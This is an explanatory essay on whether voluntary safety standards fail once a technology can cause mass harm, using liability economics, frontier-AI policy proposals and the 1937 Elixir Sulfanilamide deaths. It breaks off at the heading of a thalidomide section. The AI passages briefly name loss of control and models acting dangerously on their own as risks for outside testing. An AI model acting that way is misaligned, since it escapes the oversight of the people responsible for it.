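# Do voluntary safety standards fail when a technology can cause mass harm? Evidence from drugs, other hazardous industries and AI

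## The argument that voluntary standards fail past a threshold of harm

A voluntary standard is a safety rule that a firm may decline or abandon without breaking the law. Trade associations, insurers, engineering societies and single companies all write such standards. For example, an AI company's published promise about how it will test its own models is a voluntary standard. A mandatory rule is a safety requirement that the law sets and backs with penalties or with the power to stop an activity. Most hazardous industries work under a mixture of the two, and people who argue about the right mixture often appeal to how much harm a technology could do. According to this argument, voluntary standards are good enough while a technology can hurt only a few people at a time, but not once it can hurt a great many at once.

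Testing the argument requires defining a few more terms. Potency here means the largest harm that one product, plant or release can plausibly cause before anyone can stop it. A ladder has low potency, however many people fall off ladders in a year. A medicine sold across a country has higher potency because a hidden defect can reach thousands of patients before anyone recalls it. Coverage is the share of a hazardous activity carried out by firms that follow the standard. A non-joiner is a firm that carries out the activity without adopting the standard. A backstop is a law, regulator, insurer or buyer that can punish firms for ignoring a voluntary standard.

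The threshold claim is that voluntary standards suffice at low potency and fail above some level. The most usable definition of "suffice" is the economist's, that firms take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The claim is also that potency itself causes the failure, rather than something that happens to accompany it, such as a weak backstop or a large number of small firms. It leaves open whether a mandatory rule would do any better, since a badly designed law might also fail to control the hazard.

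### Campbell in 1937 and Amodei in 2026

Walter Campbell headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1937, when an untested liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) quotes Campbell's call for federal legal control of "highly potent drugs". He argued that manufacturers were bringing out barely tested preparations almost daily, as they pleased, and that nobody could estimate the damage. His examples included the 1937 medicine and dinitrophenol, a drug that had killed some users and blinded others and was still doing so at the time.

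Campbell was probably using "potent" as a pharmacologist would, for a drug that acts strongly in a small dose. This differs slightly from the sense above, since a mild drug with a hidden defect and millions of users could do more harm than a strong one with few. Campbell also wanted a law that went beyond potent drugs and required every medicine on the market to be safe when used as directed.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a fuller version of the argument in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear such models might someday help people make biological weapons, or act dangerously on their own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. In his view, a detailed law written then could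 easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore favoured transparency, with developers disclosing their safety procedures and tests and reporting serious incidents. Legislators could use that evidence to write narrower rules later.

By mid-2026 Amodei thought the time for those rules had come. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier AI posed real risks to computer security. He likens AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes that outside testers examine the largest models for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others) and that the government be able to block or reverse a release. This comes close to premarket review, a legal requirement that someone examine the evidence of safety before a product goes on sale. The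 essay has more than one threshold, because Amodei expects that a further step may follow if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

The AI case is a less clear example of the threshold claim than it looks. Amodei thought transparency was right for the early period, and statutes that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois soon required it. These statutes make disclosure compulsory but let the company choose its safety measures. Between 2023 and 2026, the models also became more dangerous, and people came to understand the danger better. Either change could justify binding tests, but only the increase in danger has to do with potency.

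Agreeing that AI has crossed a threshold also doesn't settle what should come next. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the legislative proposal that accompanied the essay, is more tentative than Amodei and lists several options for the power to block. In one, the government agency would have to win a lawsuit first, and in another it could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted fresh accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. This concern about self-interest is a reason to ask why rising potency should make voluntary standards fail, and there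 are at least four possible explanations.

### Liability and the limit of a firm's assets

Following a safety standard costs money, so firms need a reason to do it. The obvious one is the prospect of paying damages. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four considerations for deciding whether to leave safety to lawsuits or regulate it directly: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. The threshold claim rests mostly on whether the firm could pay, while Amodei's argument about 2023 rests mostly on who knows more about the risk.

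Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined ability to pay separately from other factors. A firm is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000 of assets will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. More generally, suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp, the disaster would do harm H, and the firm has assets A. If H is larger than A, the precaution is worth Δp × H a year to society but only Δp × A to the firm.

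Suppose a firm has $10bn and can take a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%.

| Harm from one disaster | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $90m | $90m |
| $100bn | $900m | $90m |
| $1tn | $9bn | $90m |

If the harm is $10bn and the precaution costs $40m a year, the firm takes the precaution because it comes out $50m ahead. If the harm is $1tn and the precaution costs $1bn, society would gain nine times what it spends, but the firm refuses because it would pay $1bn to save $90m. The firm would still buy the $40m precaution at the higher potency, but its willingness to pay stops rising once the harm equals its assets. Beyond that, each increase in potency widens the gap between what the firm will pay and what the precaution is worth to society. This is the only one of the four mechanisms that puts the threshold at a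 definite point.

Shavell found that a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for tends to do too much of the dangerous activity, as well as take too little care. An electric utility with $100m might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because it stands to lose only the $100m. Safety regulation does not correct this, because a firm that obeys the rules still does not pay for the losses it can be expected to cause.

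A negligence rule is one of several possible ways around the asset limit. Under this rule, a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing even if the disaster happens, which gives it a stronger incentive to take care. Shavell showed that some firms with assets below the possible harm will then take proper care. In the example, however, the rule only raises the firm's benefit from the precaution from $90m to $100m (1% of $10bn), and the precaution still costs $1bn.

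Insurance is more promising, because a premium that reflects the risk makes a firm pay every year for a catastrophe that is unlikely to happen. But the firms that most need cover have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses it would never have borne. A law could require firms to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to make firms more careful when insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful when insurers cannot. Insurers' capacity is also limited. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, puts the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company at about $20bn. US property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of around $1.1tn, so the $1tn disaster in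 the table would use up nearly all of it.

Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, reports strong evidence from studies of environmental damage that the asset limit changes behaviour, and that compulsory insurance can help. But Trout came to doubt that the asset limit is the main problem for frontier AI. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and could have paid a $20bn judgment, though many start-ups could not. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash against an accident. The simple model ignores future profits and everything else that founders care about.

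This is a fair objection to a threshold of $20bn, but a weaker one to a higher threshold. If counting future profits raises what the firm in the example stands to lose from $10bn to $50bn, the most it will pay for the precaution rises from $90m to $450m, so it still will not buy the $1bn precaution. Founders may spend the money anyway because they do not want to cause a catastrophe, but the standard then depends on their conscience, and a competitor's founders may be less scrupulous.

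This argument does not by itself show that regulation is the best alternative. Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that regulators know too little about risks and that lawsuits deter too weakly, and concludes that combining regulation and lawsuits is generally better than relying on either alone. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* recommends regulation where firms are too poor to pay for the harm they cause, but lawsuits for very improbable events, because writing and enforcing rules for them is slow and expensive. These recommendations conflict for catastrophes, which tend to be both improbable and too expensive for firms to pay for.

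### Firms that stay outside the standard

If an industry has 20 firms, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If 19 of the firms adopt a standard that cuts their risk to 0.1% each, and the other stays at 2%, the chance falls to about 4%.

That is a large success for a voluntary standard. But about half of the remaining risk comes from the one firm that didn't join, which accounts for a twentieth of the activity. It contributes 2 percentage points, while the 19 joiners together contribute 1.9. Even if a tighter standard made the joiners perfectly safe, the industry would still face a 2% chance of disaster every year, or about 18% over a decade.

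Whether a 4% annual risk is acceptable depends on how many people the disaster would kill. Coverage of 95% is adequate if the disaster would kill ten people. But if it would kill a million, a risk of nearly one in three over ten years is intolerable, and only the non-joiner can reduce it much further. The arithmetic is the same at every level of potency, but the amount of remaining risk people can tolerate changes. The threshold from this mechanism is therefore a judgment about tolerable risk, with no fixed place on the scale. The example also favors voluntary standards by assuming that the non-joiner poses only the risk every firm began with, when firms that refuse a safety standard may well be the careless ones.

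A mandatory rule helps only if it covers the developers that don't join a voluntary standard, and it may not. Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500m a year from AI or spend over $1bn a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a small developer might be able to train one while staying below these thresholds. That developer, or one in a country without the law, would be outside the mandatory rule as well as the voluntary standard.

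### The price of learning from accidents

Safety standards improve largely because things go wrong. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay Peter Wildeford wrote during the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, gives the example of a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, whose collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. This kind of trial and error is tolerable when the harm from each error is local. Wildeford worries that one failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system could do harm across the world, and in the extreme case leave no survivors to improve the standards.

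The mechanism seems sound for the extreme case, but it applies to law as well as to voluntary standards, because legislators also learn from accidents, as the Pennsylvania dam shows. Both kinds of rule have a problem when even one disaster would be too many. The argument favours law only if lawmaking is a better way to learn from something short of a disaster, such as tests and near misses. It might be, because a statute can compel a firm to report a near miss that it would rather keep quiet. This was roughly the thinking behind the transparency laws that Amodei supported.

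The success of voluntary standards then depends a good deal on whether a technology gives warning before it fails badly. Wildeford notes that a dam under strain usually shows signs of it, and fears that an AI system may not. Where small failures reliably come before large ones, voluntary standards can keep improving even at high potency.

### Competition

A precaution can also delay a firm's product, so that it loses sales to rivals. The firm in the earlier example gains $90m a year from a $40m precaution against a $10bn disaster. If rivals who do not wait would take $100m of its sales, the precaution costs it $140m, and it refuses. If every firm accepted the same delay, none would lose sales to the others, and each would be $50m better off than without the precaution. But each would do even better if it alone did not wait. Wildeford describes the AI industry as a prisoner's dilemma of this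 kind, in which firms that skip safety measures move faster and put pressure on the rest to follow. One of Wildeford's examples is Google, which gave up its pledge to keep its AI out of weapons and surveillance and cited competition among its reasons.

In this example the standard fails even though the harm is no larger than the firm's assets. Competition can therefore undermine a voluntary standard for a modest hazard, so it does not by itself create a threshold of potency above which standards fail. It supports the threshold claim only if more potent technologies need slower and more expensive precautions or attract more intense competition. That is plausible for frontier AI but not obviously true in general.

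Competition can also promote safety. Trout's survey of the economics literature separates accidents that hurt a firm's own customers from accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers who can see that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, and firms selling close substitutes may compete so hard on safety that they overspend on it. Bystanders can't put the same pressure on a firm because they don't buy from it. A meltdown or an oil spill mostly hurts people who never dealt with the company, and Trout finds that some outside discipline is most needed for large accidents of this kind. Part of the apparent effect of a technology's potency could therefore come from whether it harms customers or bystanders.

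### The case that voluntary standards can hold at any potency

The rival view is that a voluntary standard depends on its backstop, which can be strong or weak regardless of how much harm the technology can cause. The potential for greater harm may even strengthen the backstop, because when one firm's accident would ruin the whole industry's public standing, every other firm has a reason to watch its neighbours. Buyers can also refuse to deal with firms that don't join. Insurers can write safety codes, inspect the firms they cover and charge careless ones more. American car insurers also funded an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

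Each of these has a recorded weakness. The studies Trout reviews find that reputation does less to maintain safety as more firms compete. Insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win business, or coach clients to satisfy checklists rather than reduce risk. Trout thinks insurers could do a great deal of good in frontier AI, but only if legislators compel the leading developers to buy cover for catastrophes. Because this private safeguard would depend on a statute, it gives the rival view little support.

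Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because American judges can use them as evidence of reasonable practice when deciding whether a company was negligent. Judges can also require more than an industry usually does. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Voluntary standards are therefore not sharply separate from law. But a negligent firm can still lose no more than its assets. Kierans and colleagues give the example of American nuclear operators, whose liability the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped at the insurance available to them, however great the harm.

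The threat of legislation may also lead firms to behave well, provided, as Wildeford says, that governments and the public keep paying attention. Wildeford also regards voluntary standards as the normal first draft of law. Airlines, for example, worked out safety practices through their associations, and these later formed the basis of federal aviation rules. Something similar has happened with AI in the American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, found that the modest state proposals, which mirrored what the industry already did, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. This could show that voluntary practice prepares the way for law, or that it limits how demanding law can be.

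The most serious objection to mandatory rules is that early rules may fix the wrong requirements. Amodei gives good evidence for this from Anthropic, which wrote fixed lists of safety requirements for its own future models and found more than once that such lists go wrong. He says that items that turn out to matter very little can absorb 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A statute would be much harder to revise than a company's own policy. Wildeford draws a comparison with the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law under which full environmental reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have delayed clean energy projects that the law's supporters would want.

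High potency makes this dispute harder to settle because it increases the damage done both by a missing precaution and by a rule that directs everyone's attention to the wrong precaution.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence for the threshold claim would be a single industry in which a voluntary standard worked before potency rose and failed afterwards, while the firms, the standard and the backstop stayed much the same. Such cases are rare. The next best evidence is a comparison of two countries with the same hazardous product, one with a mandatory rule and the other with a voluntary standard. Without either, the details of a disaster can show whether one of the mechanisms was at work. The relevant details are whether the firm responsible had joined the standard, whether it had turned down a precaution that would have cost more than the firm stood to lose, and whether its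 rivals were gaining from skipping the same precaution.

A high-potency activity that stayed safe for decades under a widely adopted voluntary standard would be evidence against the claim, especially if no law backed the standard. Voluntary standards that collapsed over minor hazards would also be evidence against it, since they would suggest that potency was never the cause. A catastrophe under strict mandatory rules would not contradict the claim but would make it much less important.

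Even so, a few decades without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that an industry is safe. An industry with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year has about a 74% chance of getting through 30 years without one. If the annual risk is 0.1%, that chance is about 97%. A clean 30-year record is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely in the safer industry, even though its annual risk is a tenth as high.

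The written record is also biased, because histories of regulation tend to start from a law and look back for the disaster that prompted it. Ballentine's article goes from the deaths of 1937 to the drug law of 1938, and then from a second drug disaster to the amendments of 1962. Wildeford's dam example likewise ends with a dam law. Each account is accurate, but together they are not a fair sample. Suppose that 40 disasters occur and legislators pass laws in response to 10 of them. A historian who starts with those 10 laws will find a disaster behind each one, and may conclude that voluntary standards hold until a catastrophe and that law then replaces them. That history omits the 30 disasters that led to no law, as well as the voluntary standards that worked well enough that nobody wrote about them.

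## American drugs before 1938 and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

The United States began licensing makers of vaccines and antitoxins in 1902, but it did not require evidence that other new medicines were safe until 1938. Between those years, the main check on a new drug was a committee of the American Medical Association (AMA), which any manufacturer could ignore. Campbell argued for federal control after one manufacturer did ignore it, so the case is a natural first test of the threshold claim.

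### The licensing law of 1902

In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus after doctors treated them for diphtheria. The city's health department made its own diphtheria antitoxin from horse blood, with a part-time bacteriologist, a janitor as his assistant, and horses stabled at the poorhouse. One horse developed tetanus a few days after the department bled it. Older serum had run out, so the department issued serum from that bleeding, labeled with the date of an earlier one, without testing it on guinea pigs. In Camden, New Jersey, about 80 people developed tetanus after smallpox vaccination that autumn, and 11 of them died. The Camden health board found no contaminated vaccine and blamed infections at the vaccination site. But nearly all the vaccine had come from one company, H.K. Mulford of Philadelphia, and many doctors continued to suspect the vaccine.

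Within months, Congress passed the Biologics Control Act, which Theodore Roosevelt signed on July 1, 1902. It barred the sale of vaccines, serums and antitoxins across state lines unless the federal Public Health Service had licensed the plant that year. Inspectors visited ten plants and at first recommended only six for a license. Two of the other four fixed their faults and had a second inspection. Several manufacturers closed down rather than let the inspectors in.

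The large manufacturers were behind this law. Some cities and states already made their own vaccine or antitoxin, and after 1901 Massachusetts looked ready to make smallpox vaccine too. Federal licenses offered the companies a way to win back public trust and avoid a public takeover. Diphtheria deaths in Chicago had risen by a third in November 1901 because parents no longer trusted antitoxin and refused it. Strict rules would also be hardest on small competitors. Parke-Davis, one of the first companies to sell antitoxin, told the Public Health Service that "the regulations cannot be too stringent for us". A Congress that generally disliked regulating business passed the bill in under three months, with no hearing, no floor debate and no recorded vote. The Service's papers on the bill have not survived, so the evidence for the manufacturers' role is partly circumstantial, but the bill's speed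 is hard to explain any other way.

The 1901 deaths are poor evidence for the threshold claim, because a city government made the worst batch, and it had no shareholders to protect and no reason to fear bankruptcy. The deaths are more relevant to the rival view that an industry with a shared reputation will police itself. The antitoxin makers had just seen someone else's mistake damage their shared reputation, and they responded by asking for a law.

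### What the 1906 Act left out

Most medicines were not biological products, and from 1906 the Food and Drugs Act covered them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*, the act forbade adulteration and misbranding in interstate commerce but had few specific requirements. Roughly, a drug was adulterated if it was weaker or less pure than its seller claimed, and misbranded if its label was false.

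Neither offense had much to do with whether the drug was safe. David Cavers, a law professor who later helped to draft the 1906 Act's replacement, points out in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) that the 1906 Act did not ban harmful drugs. The government could not stop the sale of even a lethal medicine if it met its own stated standard and carried an honest label.

A manufacturer could also label a drug honestly while disclosing almost nothing about it. Hoge, counsel to an association of packaged-medicine makers, makes this point in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*. The old law required manufacturers to declare alcohol, morphine, cocaine and a few other listed substances, but almost nothing else. "Silence brought immunity", Hoge writes. If a label did make false medical claims, the government had to prove that the maker intended fraud, a condition Congress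 added in a 1912 amendment. Cavers cites a horse liniment that was later sold as a cure for tuberculosis. The government took ten years and spent $75,000 to get the tuberculosis claim off the label.

### The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry

The AMA had set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905, a year before the Act. Morris Fishbein's *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection* describes the Council's main purpose as advising the editor of the AMA's journal on which medicines to accept advertisements for. Fishbein edited the journal himself, and he writes as a proud insider.

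To pass the AMA's review, a product had to have a known composition and established merit. The AMA built a laboratory to check manufacturers' claims about composition. It listed accepted products in a yearly book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, and accepted advertisements in its publications only for those products. It also published its criticisms of products that had failed, and collected many of them in *Propaganda for Reform*. Manufacturers paid nothing for a review. The AMA funded the reviews with income from its publications, chiefly the journal, so it lost income whenever it turned an advertiser away.

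This voluntary standard had independent testing and a real penalty for failing, but the penalty only affected manufacturers who wanted to advertise in the AMA's pages, and other medical journals were slow to help. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905), an editorial from the Council's first year, complains that hardly any of these journals had mentioned the Council's report on acetanilid painkillers three months after it came out. The same editorial says that manufacturers with nothing to conceal welcomed the Council, while unscrupulous ones resented it. If so, the firms most likely to submit their drugs were those that least needed checking.

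The Council's coverage is hard to quantify. It dealt only with medicines sold to the medical profession. A separate AMA bureau investigated the "patent medicines" that people bought for themselves, but could do little more than publicize what it found. Even for prescription drugs, the system relied on doctors to consult the Council's list, and those who didn't could prescribe whatever a salesman offered.

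### From the laboratory to 240 gallons

Sulfanilamide was the first sulfa drug, and it worked very well against streptococcal infections. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018) mentions that the drug had saved President Franklin Roosevelt's son. It came as a tablet or powder. Several people realized that a liquid would sell, but sulfanilamide was hard to dissolve.

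In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South were asking for a liquid form of sulfanilamide. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The product was about 10% sulfanilamide and 72% diethylene glycol, with water, raspberry flavoring and saccharin. The company's laboratory checked its appearance, flavor and fragrance. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the solvent, although medical journals had already published evidence that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

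Shipments began on September 4 and totaled 240 gallons. EBSCO's *Elixir sulfanilamide scandal* counts 633 commercial lots and 671 samples for physicians, with a label that named only one ingredient, sulfanilamide. The first deaths came within three weeks. Victims stopped passing urine, and most were ill and in severe pain for one to three weeks before their kidneys failed completely. Many were children with sore throats.

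Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the AMA about the deaths on October 11. The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the AMA issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days after the AMA did, from a physician in New York. The voluntary body was good at finding out what had gone wrong, but it had never seen the elixir beforehand because Massengill had not submitted it to the Council. The Council had not accepted any Massengill product, or a solution of sulfanilamide from any company.

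The Council would probably have caught the problem. Its most basic rule was that it had to know what was in a medicine, and any reviewer who learned that this one was nearly three-quarters diethylene glycol could have found the published warnings. This is an inference, because the Council never reviewed the elixir.

### The recall

By the time FDA inspectors reached Bristol, the company already knew about the deaths and had sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors, asking for the product back without mentioning that it was lethal. The FDA insisted on a second round of telegrams warning that the product might be dangerous to life. The agency then assigned nearly its whole field force, 239 inspectors and chemists, to find what was still missing.

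Ballentine describes how much of the search for the elixir depended on people who had reasons to keep quiet. A Texas salesman said where it had gone only after state authorities jailed him. A Georgia druggist told an inspector that only one customer had taken it, and had come to no harm. An inspector in Bristol examined the returned bottle and found twice as much missing as the druggist had admitted. Two more customers had bought some and died. A South Carolina doctor denied that any of five patients had died, but four had. An inspector found one victim's bottle on his grave, where the family had left it by custom.

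The searchers recovered 234 gallons and one pint. The rest, just under six gallons or about 2.4% of what the company had made, accounted for all the deaths. Early counts of the deaths were low. A magazine report of November 1, 1937, reprinted in Bottles and Extras' *Fatal Remedy* (2008), gave at least 41. The Secretary of Agriculture's report to Congress later that year confirmed 73, and Cavers thought the true figure might be over 90. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) gives 105, and Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* divides the same total into 71 adults and 34 children. A case-by-case list in US Deadly Events' *1937 — Sep-Oct, Elixir Sulfanilamide poisoning* adds up to between 98 and 106, depending on how one treats the doubtful cases. About 105 seems a safe figure.

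At the rate of 105 deaths from six gallons, the full 240 gallons would have killed about 4,300 people. This is only a rough guide to how many people the product could have killed, because the news would have frightened off many buyers even without a recall. But it does show how much the death toll depends on the means of stopping a product as well as on the product itself. The FDA needed almost all its inspectors to retrieve 240 gallons. A company with ten times Massengill's sales could have shipped more than the agency could track down.

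The legal basis for the search was very thin. Selling an untested poison as medicine was not an offense. But "elixir" properly meant a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none, so the FDA could seize it as misbranded, which it did 25 times. Had Massengill called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to act. Ballentine thinks many more people would then have died. More deaths were likely, but perhaps not as many as this suggests, because there were only 25 seizures for 633 shipments, and most of the stock must have been returned without one.

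### The penalty

The criminal case depended on the same word. The National Library of Medicine's *Adulteration and misbranding of Elixir Sulfanilamide*, an official notice of the judgment, records that the court threw out some counts and that Samuel Massengill, the owner, pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $16,800, the figure histories usually give. A second notice in the library's collection records another guilty plea and a further $9,300, for a total of $26,100, or about $250 for each death.

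The civil suits cost Massengill more. By October 1938, TIME reported, relatives of the dead had collected over $150,000, more than half of the $300,000 at which it had put the company's assets the previous December. Massengill had denied any responsibility, saying the company had met a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the result. TIME's *Medicine* describes a circular to customers in which he suggested that the sulfanilamide might be to blame, although pathologists working for the FDA had already traced the deaths to the solvent. Watkins, the chemist, killed himself.

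### What the deaths changed in Congress

A bill to replace the 1906 Act had been before Congress for more than four years when the elixir went on sale. Rexford Tugwell, an official at the Department of Agriculture, started the work in early 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the first version that June. Cavers, who was on the drafting committee and admits he is a biased judge, names several groups that obstructed the bill. Makers of packaged medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. Publishers worried about their advertising revenue. The Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control over advertising, and apple growers wanted the courts to be able to overturn limits on lead and arsenic residues from their sprays.

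The AMA also did little to get a mandatory standard, though it ran the voluntary one and could see better than anyone how many products escaped it. It sent no witness to the first hearings, only a written complaint about the rule-making powers in the bill. At the next hearings its representative gave what Cavers calls tepid support.

None of the bills before 1937 would have required premarket review. Copeland's first version banned any drug that was dangerous when used as its label directed. That would have given the FDA a proper reason to seize the elixir, but only once it was on sale and someone had noticed the harm. The drafters had been working within the existing system, in which the FDA acted against products already on the market. Cavers thought that Congress would never have passed a licensing system, and doubted that anyone yet knew how to run one for drugs. He therefore concluded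 that the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills.

This is the most useful point in his account because it distinguishes whether a mandatory rule existed from whether that rule required the precaution that mattered. Congress could have replaced the voluntary system in 1934 with a law that its supporters considered strong, and Massengill could still have shipped 240 gallons without testing them.

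The deaths led Congress to require evidence of safety before a new drug could be sold. Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs within weeks, the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938, and a fuller version from the House went into the main bill. Under the 1938 Act, a company that wanted to sell a drug not generally recognized as safe had to send the government its safety tests, the drug's full composition, a description of how it was made, and the proposed label. The Secretary of Agriculture could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. If the Secretary did nothing for 60 days, or 180 if the government had asked for more time, the company could start selling the drug without approval, although official histories call the system premarket approval. Congress dealt with this weakness in 1962.

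It is less certain that the deaths also got the main bill passed. According to the FDA's history, public outcry carried it through Congress. The Food and Drug Law Institute agrees that the crisis pushed it into law, but gives much of the credit to women's groups that had campaigned for it for years. Cavers gives the deaths a narrower role. He thought the fight was over what the law would contain, and that there had seldom been any doubt that some law would pass. The bill was still in trouble in June 1938, when the House approved a clause that would have let a single district court block a regulation nationwide. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept the clause, and negotiators softened it at the last moment. It is hard to believe there was a great public outcry when, five months after Roosevelt signed the law, consumer groups were still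 writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

The timing gives some support to the official version. The Senate had passed bills in 1935 and 1937 and the House had passed one in 1936, but all of them had stalled. The final bill became law about eight months after the deaths. The disaster clearly produced the new-drug section and may have sped up the rest.

### The deaths that led to no law

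Campbell's statement in 1937 listed other medicines that had been hurting people for years. Besides dinitrophenol, he named cinchophen, a painkiller for rheumatism that had caused fatal liver damage, and preparations of thyroid and radium. He gave no totals, so the harm they did can't be compared with the elixir's. In 1930, a drink made from Jamaica ginger had also paralyzed people across the Southwest and caused a national scare. Congress amended the 1906 Act five times before replacing it, but none of the amendments dealt with the safety of medicines.

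The weaknesses of the 1906 Act were already known. From 1933 the FDA had shown visitors an exhibition, nicknamed the "Chamber of Horrors", of harmful and useless products that the Act did not let it deal with properly. Some had killed people. Cavers says the exhibition gradually attracted a good deal of attention, helped by the industry's furious attacks on it. But it took four more years and the elixir deaths to get a premarket test into the bill.

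The most likely explanation is that the elixir's harm was sudden and easy to see. It killed about 105 people in roughly six weeks, all with the same unusual symptoms, and investigators could trace every bottle to one company. Cinchophen injured people one at a time, and many of them were already sick. Political scientists call a sudden, visible disaster a focusing event because it draws public and political attention to a hazard. Poisonings spread over a longer period seldom draw that attention, even when they kill as many people.

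How readily Congress regulates after a disaster seems to depend on more than the number of deaths. About two dozen people died in 1901, and Congress passed a licensing law in its next session with almost no discussion. Around four times as many died in 1937, when the drug industry's opponents in Congress had already been trying to pass a law for four years. The obvious difference is that the big antitoxin makers wanted regulation and many of the drug makers did not.

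The older drug deaths also matter for the threshold claim. The voluntary system had been letting dangerous drugs through all along, at levels of harm that drew less attention, and the main change in 1937 was in the political response.

### Which mechanism was at work

Of the four mechanisms, the non-joiner problem gets by far the most support from this case. The Council's standard was probably good enough, but Massengill was outside it. The Council's only real penalty was to keep a company's advertisements out of the doctors' journal. Massengill could do without them because it reached doctors in person, through some 200 traveling salesmen and free samples.

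Doctors could have provided a backstop by refusing to prescribe drugs the Council had not accepted, but many prescribed such drugs anyway. Reputation ought to make a company careful, but in this case it made the company's customers less careful. A. S. Calhoun, a Mississippi physician who lost six patients, wrote that he had prescribed the medicine on the word of "a great and reputable pharmaceutical firm".

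The limit on a firm's assets explains much less. Massengill was able to pay damages of $150,000 for 105 deaths, or about $1,400 each. If all 240 gallons had reached patients, the same rate would have produced claims of about $6m, twenty times the company's assets of $300,000. But even if it could lose no more than those assets, the company had good reason to check the solvent. If it had put the chance that the solvent was lethal at only 1%, avoiding that risk would have been worth $3,000 to it, which is surely more than the cost of looking up diethylene glycol in a medical library. Shavell's model predicts that a firm in this position will check. Massengill didn't, apparently because nobody there thought the solvent might be dangerous. The threat of larger damages does little to make a company check for a risk it hasn't thought of.

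There is also little sign that competition played a part. None of the accounts describes a rival that Massengill was trying to beat, and its laboratory took the time to check the fragrance. Still, others had seen the market for a liquid, and the company went from a salesman's report to nationwide shipping in about three months, which suggests some hurry.

Medical journals and injuries from earlier drugs had provided warnings, but neither the voluntary system nor Congress made good use of them. The law changed in response to the elixir only because it killed so many people so quickly.

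The new-drug section dealt well with companies that stayed outside the AMA's voluntary program, because it applied to every company that shipped a new drug across state lines. An application for the elixir would have shown a government scientist that it contained diethylene glycol before the first bottle left Bristol. But the manufacturer had to recognize that a product was new enough to need an application, and Massengill, who thought of the elixir as a familiar drug in a more convenient form, might not have sent one.

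## Thalidomide under different drug laws, and Britain's voluntary review committee

Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in about 46 countries in the late 1950s and early 1960s. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, it could stop her baby's arms, legs, ears or internal organs from forming properly. It injured at least 10,000 children worldwide. Because companies sold the same drug under different laws, thalidomide allows a comparison between countries that the elixir of 1937 did not.

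### One drug in three countries

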